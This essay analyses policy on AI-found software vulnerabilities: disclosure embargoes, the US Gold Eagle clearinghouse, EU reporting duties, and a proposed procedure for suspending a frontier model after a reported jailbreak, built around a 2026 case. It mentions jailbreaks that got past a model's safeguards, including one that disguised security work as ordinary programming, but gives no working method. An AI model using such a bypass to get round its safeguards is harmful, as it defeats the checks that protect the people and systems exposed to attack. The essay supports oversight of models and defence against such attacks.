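The thread was still active in May. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle wrote that developers of the Linux kernel and of three widely used DNS servers, which translate web addresses into numerical ones, seemed to share Stanley's view. ROI AI, a vendor that promotes AI tools for filtering security reports, said publication was "absurd" because it helps attackers and puts maintainers under time pressure. The company added that duplicate reports are useful because they show which flaws to fix first.

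Jacob Bachmeyer replied that keeping a flaw secret can delay the patch, for instance because fewer people can work on the fix and they have to avoid the project's public tools. He agreed that duplicates are informative but drew the opposite conclusion, that maintainers should consider ending the embargo because attackers may also have found a flaw that several people have found. He also suspected that he was arguing with a machine built to advertise a product. ROI AI (2026) wrote back that developers can fix a flaw in public without revealing sensitive details. This is a sensible compromise for a routine bug, though attackers can often work out a flaw from the code that fixes it.

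In November, a researcher, Sean Bales, published 33 claimed flaws in N-central, software that IT firms use to manage customers' computers remotely, along with code to exploit them. There was no embargo, and he had not told the vendor, N-able, beforehand. Attackers tried to exploit decoy systems overnight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *N-able Rushes Out N-central Fixes After 33 Zero-Days Go Public*. N-able took its hosted service offline the same day. The next day it issued an urgent update that covered seven CVE numbers and disabled a main feature. Bales argued that publishing forces vendors to fix flaws quickly, and N-able did move quickly. But it had paid staff and a service it could switch off, which a volunteer project usually lacks, and the exploit code for all 33 flaws stayed public. The article doesn't mention whether Bales used AI to find the flaws.

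### How the chance of rediscovery changes the best embargo

Suppose a model finds a flaw in a mail server, and the maintainers need 90 days to fix it whether or not the public knows. If an attacker also finds the flaw secretly, before the finder publishes it, the attacker breaks into 10 servers a day because no owner knows to defend against it. If the finder publishes before the patch is ready, many attackers learn of the flaw, but most owners turn off the affected feature, and attackers break into six servers a day.

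Keeping the flaw secret leads to an expected daily loss of 10 servers multiplied by the chance that an attacker already knows about it, compared with six servers if the finder publishes. The finder should therefore publish once that chance passes 60%. The date depends on how likely an attacker is to rediscover the flaw each day.

| Daily chance that an attacker finds the flaw | Chance that an attacker knows after 30 days | Best embargo |
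|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 14% | Until the patch on day 90 |
| 2% | 45% | About 46 days |
| 10% | 96% | About 9 days |

A flaw that only an expensive search can find might belong in the top row, and one that a free model finds in an afternoon might belong in the bottom row. If the maintainers see an attack, the chance rises to 100% and they should publish immediately. This is why Anthropic and Project Zero have much shorter deadlines for flaws that attackers are already using.

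The answer also depends on whether users can act on the news. If owners couldn't turn off the feature, they might lose 12 servers a day after publication instead of six. Secrecy would then be better until the patch arrived, even if an attacker certainly knew about the flaw already. Stanley's argument for dropping embargoes therefore requires both that flaws are easy to rediscover and that publication helps users protect themselves or brings the patch forward, as Bachmeyer believes it can. Nobody in the thread gave measured rates of rediscovery, so maintainers have to guess which row applies to them. Duplicate reports are probably their best clue.

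### The US vulnerability clearinghouse

The US government has set up a clearinghouse to reduce duplicate work and get patches out faster. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), required the Treasury Secretary on June 2 to form it within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, decide which to fix first and help distribute patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, take part voluntarily.

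The White House launched Gold Eagle on July 14 to handle flaws in software. It is separate from the clearinghouse for jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* explains that Gold Eagle's software takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify then become cases in CERT/CC's VINCE system. Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

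In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Moussouris said that a body that confirms findings, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected would have "real value". She was less hopeful about coordinating the search for flaws, since researchers outside the program will keep scanning whatever they like. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thought the government could help most by telling people about a flaw and how to respond to it. A power company, for example, may need advice on how to protect an industrial system it can't patch.

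The clearinghouse could easily develop its own backlog, because software can remove duplicate reports at almost any volume, but a person still has to write to each volunteer maintainer and agree on a disclosure date. Moussouris said CERT/CC doesn't have the money for enough analysts, and Cybersecurity Dive warns that reports could wait weeks or months. CISA, which helps to run Gold Eagle, lost about a third of its staff after early 2025. The White House says the agency has since added more than 200 people and expects over 400 more, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

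Alex Stamos, now at the AI security company Corridor, would rather the government rebuild CISA, which already had this job. Moussouris also objects to putting the Treasury in charge, because researchers and vendors have trusted CERT/CC for decades but have no trust in the Treasury as a coordinator.

Gold Eagle also depends on a law that may lapse, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats and defenses. A senior official told reporters that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that Congress has extended the law only to December 11, 2026, but that a bill the House has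 passed would keep it in force through 2035. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), advises companies to ask whether contracts could protect them if the law expires.

### Reporting duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

Gold Eagle is voluntary, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required some reports since September 11, 2026. Manufacturers of products with digital elements, such as routers or accounting programs, must report a vulnerability in their products when they learn that attackers are actively exploiting it. The Act does not place this duty on whoever finds the flaw.

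The manufacturer then has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The reports go through a shared platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Severe security incidents that affect a product have similar early deadlines.

Most of the flaws that AI models find don't trigger this duty, because there is no evidence that anyone has exploited them. If Claude found a flaw in a router and Anthropic told the manufacturer, the manufacturer could fix it without informing any government. If attackers then found and exploited the same flaw, the manufacturer would have to report it within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation. As flaws become easier to rediscover, manufacturers could therefore have to report more of the flaws that were disclosed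 to them privately, sometimes before a patch exists.

These rules generally don't cover volunteers who publish open-source code without a commercial purpose. But a company that sells a product containing their code must follow the rules, and its deadline may lead it to press the volunteers for a quick fix.

### Who may see unpatched flaws

When Anthropic gave selected organizations its Mythos models under Project Glasswing, it first required them to keep their findings confidential. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that in May, after critics warned that smaller organizations could be left exposed, Anthropic let participants share findings with others if they followed responsible disclosure practices. Quartz (2026) cites a letter to Amodei from Representative Josh Gottheimer, who argued that no contract should stop anyone from warning others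 about urgent risks. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for findings to reach more bank supervisors.

Gottheimer is right that a bank shouldn't need Anthropic's permission to warn its software supplier. But an embargo provides little secrecy once hundreds of organizations have been warned. Dahlman advised the mailing list to assume that anyone who receives a report may leak it. If each of 200 recipients independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking a flaw, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%.

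Gold Eagle's central collection of flaws would attract thieves, as a clearinghouse for jailbreaks would, and Moussouris called it a "juicy target". In July, officials were still building a way to distribute flaws to participants without leaks, according to The Record. Gold (2026) reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that the White House declined to name the companies involved. In November, hackers got into some systems at the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*. Nobody has reported a connection to Gold Eagle, but the Treasury, which houses it, is clearly a target.

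Some organizations that learn of a flaw early can also use that knowledge for their own benefit. When OpenAI finds a flaw in someone else's software, its disclosure team checks whether OpenAI uses that software and alerts the relevant staff. Any company would want to protect itself, but this gives OpenAI a head start over the software's other users. The NSA, which the Treasury had to consult on the clearinghouse, collects foreign intelligence and defends US systems, and knowing about an unpatched flaw helps with both. Section 2(d) doesn't bar agencies from using a flaw before its patch is ready. Without such a ban, foreign maintainers may hesitate to send reports to Gold Eagle.

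Full details should go only to people who can write or test the fix. Organizations that can't fix the code but can protect themselves need much less. A water utility, for instance, needs to know which device to disconnect, but not how an attack on it works. WaterISAC is a suitable channel for this information. Its *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* describes how the group takes part in Gold Eagle and passes usable information to water companies. Even a short instruction could help an attacker find the flaw, so the sender should wait until a workaround is ready and the most exposed utilities can apply it immediately.

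## Rules for suspending a model after a reported flaw

A developer can often repair a jailbreak while people keep using the model, or it can withdraw the model until the repair is ready. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 this way in June 2026, under a US order issued about a day after officials heard of Amazon's finding. When Anthropic announced the model's return, it noted that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak.

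### Who can withdraw a model

The developer can switch off a hosted model at any time if its contracts with customers allow it. It can also take smaller steps, such as sending one kind of request to a weaker model.

The US government used export controls, which restrict what companies may send abroad. They also apply inside the country, because US law treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). A hospital in Ohio would therefore need to know whether the engineer using Fable 5 was a Canadian citizen. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that the rule can extend to indirect use, such as when a company's software automatically passes a foreign employee's request to the model. The law firm describes the June directive as the first known use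 of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

Officials can also informally ask a developer to limit a release. According to *Policy Pulse*, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, and on June 26 the company previewed it only to customers the government had approved. A developer that has just seen a competitor lose its best model is unlikely to refuse, and an informal request leaves little for a court to review.

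The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Under Article 93, it can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can evaluate the model first, or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can accept binding commitments from the company instead of a withdrawal. It has to state its grounds, and the company normally gets at least ten working days to respond unless the case is too urgent.

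That is far longer than the 90 minutes Anthropic got in June, according to a person close to the company. But the Commission's powers are meant for companies that break their duties under the Act and for risks large enough to affect the whole EU. One narrow jailbreak probably wouldn't justify withdrawing a model.

### Legal doubts about the June directive

The government did not publish the directive or name its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that it was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a license for activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has regularly sent these "is-informed" letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific customers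 in China. The June directive applied to every foreign national, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented.

If Just Security has identified the right power, Commerce would have to explain how a bypass for finding software flaws relates to weapons of mass destruction. It may have an explanation, but outsiders haven't seen one and so can't assess it.

It is also doubtful whether using a hosted model is an export, because the model stays on the developer's servers and the user receives only text. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), Commerce used to advise that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. That advice was about rented computing power, but an AI developer could make a similar argument. Commerce could reply that a detailed answer about how to attack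 a system is itself technology it may control.

A developer would find it hard to test these arguments in court. ECRA exempts Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge a federal agency. A developer could still argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but the case could easily take longer than the suspension. Anthropic negotiated, and the government lifted the controls after 18 days.

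Just Security suggests that Commerce could end the speculation about its motives by publishing guidance on the threat, the steps that would remove it, and whether other companies' models have similar weaknesses. It adds that if the government doesn't want broader safety rules for AI, Commerce may have no option but to keep issuing private, one-off directives.

### US rules since June

On November 15, Commerce announced a rule on remote access to advanced AI chips. It mainly limits the computing power that data centers outside China can provide to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule does not address the withdrawal of models, but two of its provisions could affect a future suspension.

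The first removes a Biden-era export control on the weights of advanced models, which the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) dates the change to November 19. The second lets Commerce notify companies individually that they need a license to export specified items to certain people or places. Without the general control on weights, Commerce would probably have to use an individual letter again to restrict a model quickly, though it is unclear whether the new provision covers hosted models.

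WilmerHale questions whether the Commerce Department has the legal authority for every part of the rule. The department had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have expanded its powers over cloud computing, but Congress has not passed it.

More changes may follow in early 2027. In October, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force and gave it 120 days to recommend a federal response to AI risks. Its work includes reviewing how AI companies report breaches and hacks, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Suspension rules would fit within that review.

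### Testing before release

The executive order of June 2 was supposed to let the government examine dangerous models before their release. Section 3 of the White House's published text gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

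All of this is voluntary. The order states that Section 3 does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. But Section 5 leaves agencies' existing powers intact, and Commerce used one of them against Anthropic ten days later. When the controls ended, CyberScoop reported, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". His wording suggests that Anthropic needed approval of a kind that Section 3 does not authorize. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic" and suggested that it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

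The order has no rules for what should happen when someone reports a flaw after a model's launch. Anthropic has since made promises that partly fill this gap. It will give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and assign staff to work with government testers. It will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share its new safeguards so that the government can test them. It has also offered computing power for government research and wants to help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry. But none of these promises covers what would justify withdrawing a model or who would decide.

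CAISI would be the obvious agency to check a reported jailbreak. By May, it had completed more than 40 evaluations (Edwards 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers often give it models with reduced safeguards. But CAISI had little influence on the decision about Fable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before the shutdown, and that neither AI companies nor other federal agencies are legally required to listen to it.

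CAISI also appears to have stopped publishing its assessments of individual models. In June, a *Wall Street Journal* report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, said that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop while they implemented the executive order. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the White House's reply neither confirmed nor denied it. On June 26, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking the administration to let CAISI publish, but the letter cites the newspaper, so it isn't independent confirmation.

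Better evidence came on November 8, when the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). The halt therefore seems well established, although the claim about who ordered it still depends on unnamed sources. The halt doesn't cover everything the center produces. On November 24, under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), it asked for comments on a draft guide to testing methods, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A methods guide is useful to testers, but it doesn't show the public whether a particular model's safeguards work.

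### A procedure for suspensions

A better procedure could combine existing proposals with lessons from the June case. The last column of the table shows which parts someone has already proposed or tried. The time limits are inferences and would need testing in practice.

| Step | What it requires | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Written finding | Officials give the developer the evidence and state what would end the order | Just Security proposes public guidance on the threat and the remedy. Giving the evidence to the developer first is an inference |
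| Independent test | A tester outside the company reproduces the jailbreak | Anthropic offers its safeguards for government testing. Making a test a condition of suspension is an inference |
| Comparison | The tester gives other available tools the same tasks | Anthropic proposes comparing tools to rate severity. Having an outsider do it is an inference |
| Developer's answer | The developer has 24 hours to respond in writing | EU law provides a longer period. The 24 hours are an inference |
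| Matched response | Officials use the mildest measure that controls the risk | Anthropic proposes matching its own response to severity. Applying this to governments is an inference |
| Access for defenders | Vetted defenders keep the model unless they are part of the risk | The government restored Mythos 5 to selected organizations first. Keeping their access from the start is an inference |
| Expiry date | The order ends after a set time unless officials renew it with new evidence | Inference |
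| Review | Someone outside the deciding agency examines each renewal, and a public report follows | Anthropic calls for a "durable, transparent process". The details are an inference |

The written finding should name the behavior that worries officials, such as "writes working exploits for flaws that no other public model can exploit". A phrase like "national security concerns" is too vague for the developer to know what to fix or the tester to know what to check. If officials have a second reason for acting, such as a foreign group's access to the model, they should put it in a separate finding because it needs different evidence and a different remedy.

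Choosing the tester is difficult. CAISI has the right access, but two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. A tester that answers to the White House may find it hard to disagree with a suspension the White House wants. The center also has only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI.

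AISI would be a good second tester. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable and Mythos list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. But AISI is a foreign agency, and the June directive required government approval for all foreign access. A suspension order would therefore need to exempt the testers who check whether it is justified.

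For the comparison, the testers should add new and difficult tasks to the finder's examples and report how many attempts each model needed.

The response to a jailbreak could have four levels, matched to its severity. The developer would fix a low-severity jailbreak through its normal repair process. For a medium-severity one, it would agree to a deadline and block more requests in the meantime. For a high-severity one, it would turn off the affected capability for everyone except verified users. Officials would suspend the whole public model only for a critical jailbreak that milder measures couldn't contain. Anthropic has promised to start deploying temporary safeguards as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, and is creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

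Continued access for defenders would also serve the executive order's goals. Section 2 directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organizations can't rely on a tool that may suddenly become unavailable. To maintain their access, the developer needs to know who they are before an emergency. Anthropic's checks on applicants for verified access now make this easier. Organizations would also need to know which of their staff and software use the model, and Greenberg Traurig advises them to work this out now.

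### The case for acting first

The strongest reason to skip these steps is speed. If a jailbreak lets criminals attack power grids or banks, they could keep attacking while the developer tests the model. Suspending a model by mistake also does less lasting harm than waiting too long, because the developer can restore the model but can't undo a blackout.

Whether to suspend a model immediately depends on how likely the danger is and how bad it would be. Suppose a suspension does one unit of harm per hour to users and defenders, and a real critical jailbreak would do 20. Officials should suspend the model if they think the chance that the jailbreak is real and critical is above 5%. If they put the chance at 20%, they should suspend it immediately, even though the jailbreak is probably either not real or not critical.

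The same reasoning shows why the suspension should be short. Suppose an independent test confirms 90% of critical jailbreaks and wrongly confirms 5% of other reports. If the test finds nothing, the chance of a critical jailbreak falls from 20% to under 3%, which is below the 5% threshold, so the model should return. If the test confirms the jailbreak, the chance rises to about 82%, and the suspension should continue. The figures are invented, but the result holds in many cases where officials have weak evidence of a severe danger but can quickly get better evidence.

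The procedure therefore needs an emergency version. Officials could suspend a model immediately for up to 72 hours, as long as they sent the written finding with the order. The independent test, the comparison and the developer's answer would take place within that period. Officials could extend the order by seven days at a time, but only if the tests supported the finding or if they could explain to the reviewer why the tests weren't complete.

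Officials may also be unable to share their best evidence. The NSA might know from intercepted messages that a foreign group is using a jailbreak, and revealing this could expose how the agency found out. In that case, the written finding could have a public summary and a classified part for the developer's staff with security clearances. CAISI's agreements already provide for testing in classified settings, so secrecy need not prevent an independent test. If officials couldn't show the evidence even to those staff, a cleared reviewer outside the deciding agency should still see it.

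Secrecy would still make the process less fair, because the developer might have to answer an accusation it couldn't fully read. Ignoring intelligence about real attacks would be worse. Early expiry dates matter most for these suspensions because fewer people can notice a mistake.

Another objection is that developers will play down any finding that threatens a model, because they lose money every day it is offline. This is a good reason not to treat Anthropic's own comparison as decisive in a case like the one in June, but a much weaker reason for officials to decide alone, since an outside tester with access to the model without its safeguards can check both sides' claims.

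### The June case under this procedure

The emergency version would have given officials the quick suspension they wanted in June, but they would soon have had to justify it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the procedure would require |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, June 11 | Amazon's finding reached the government | Officials send the finding to Anthropic and the testers |
| Friday, June 12 | Commerce issued its directive, and Anthropic shut off both models | An emergency order suspends Fable 5 for 72 hours, while vetted users keep Mythos 5 |
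| Saturday, June 13 | Both models were offline, and the two sides disagreed in public | Anthropic answers in writing, and testers try the bypass on Fable 5 and the same tasks on weaker models |
| Monday, June 15 | Both models were offline | The order expires unless officials have grounds to extend it |
| Monday, June 22 | Both models were offline | A first extension would end, and officials would need new evidence for another |
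| Friday, June 26 | Some US organizations regained Mythos 5 | Vetted users never lost it |
| Tuesday, June 30 | The government lifted the controls | Any remaining order would be in its third extension |
| Wednesday, July 15 | Fable 5 had been back for two weeks | If the order ended on June 15, the public report is due 30 days later |

If the testers had confirmed Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same work, the finding would have received a low severity rating. Fable 5 would have returned on June 15, and Anthropic would have improved its classifier while people used the model.

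Anthropic could also have taken a milder first step by sending all programming requests to Opus 4.8 for three days and keeping Fable 5 available for everything else. Blocking only obvious security requests wouldn't have stopped the bypass, because it presented security work as ordinary programming. Programmers would have lost the stronger model, but people using it for other work, such as teaching or translation, would have kept it.

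The procedure might also have gone worse for Anthropic. By June 11, AISI had a jailbreak that sometimes worked on multi-step tasks, which sounds more dangerous than what Amazon found. If the testers had included it, they might have had good reason to extend the suspension by a week. They might also have needed more time to test Amazon's bypass on harder flaws. Either way, Anthropic and the public would have known which finding kept the model offline.

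The procedure wouldn't have resolved the reported concern about a China-linked group's access to Mythos. Officials would have needed a separate written finding on that concern before they could restrict the accounts or organizations involved. If they couldn't tell which users were a risk, they might have had to suspend Mythos 5 as well.

### How suspensions affect finders

People who find a flaw may not report it if doing so could get a model they depend on suspended. There is little direct evidence of this so far. Pliny the Liberator gave fear of more suspensions as one reason for withholding a jailbreak he claimed to have found, but he was talking about publishing the method rather than reporting it, and one person's statement can't show how common the fear is. People who decide not to report a flaw rarely announce it, so the effect would be hard to measure even if it were large.

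Suspensions still give people a reason not to report flaws. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so its report led to its own customers losing Fable 5. An independent researcher has less to lose but also gains less from reporting. Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks pays nothing, and a suspension could leave a consultant without their main tool for weeks. A consultant who finds a minor bypass may decide that reporting it isn't worth even a small risk of a suspension.

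Reporting a flaw only to the developer doesn't remove the risk that the report will lead to a suspension. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, so finders should assume that officials may hear about anything serious they submit. The government may need these reports to warn other companies or look for attacks, so asking Anthropic to keep them to itself would be a poor solution. It would be better for officials to promise not to suspend a model solely because a developer had received a report, and to act only after an independent test or, in an emergency, on written evidence of severe danger.

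Under an order like the one in June, foreign finders would lose access even if the developer kept the model running for US citizens, so they couldn't check whether the fix worked. *Policy Pulse* also points out that security researchers and people who run disclosure programs were not among the vetted defenders who got early access to the most capable models. A suspension order should therefore let the finder keep a monitored test account, whatever their nationality, unless officials have specific evidence against them.

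A company could exaggerate a flaw in a competitor's model to get the government to take it offline, and could easily do so in a private phone call to a senior official. The written finding would discourage this if it named the source to the developer and the reviewer, or at least disclosed that the source was a competitor. The independent test would then show whether the complaint was true, which matters more than why someone made it.
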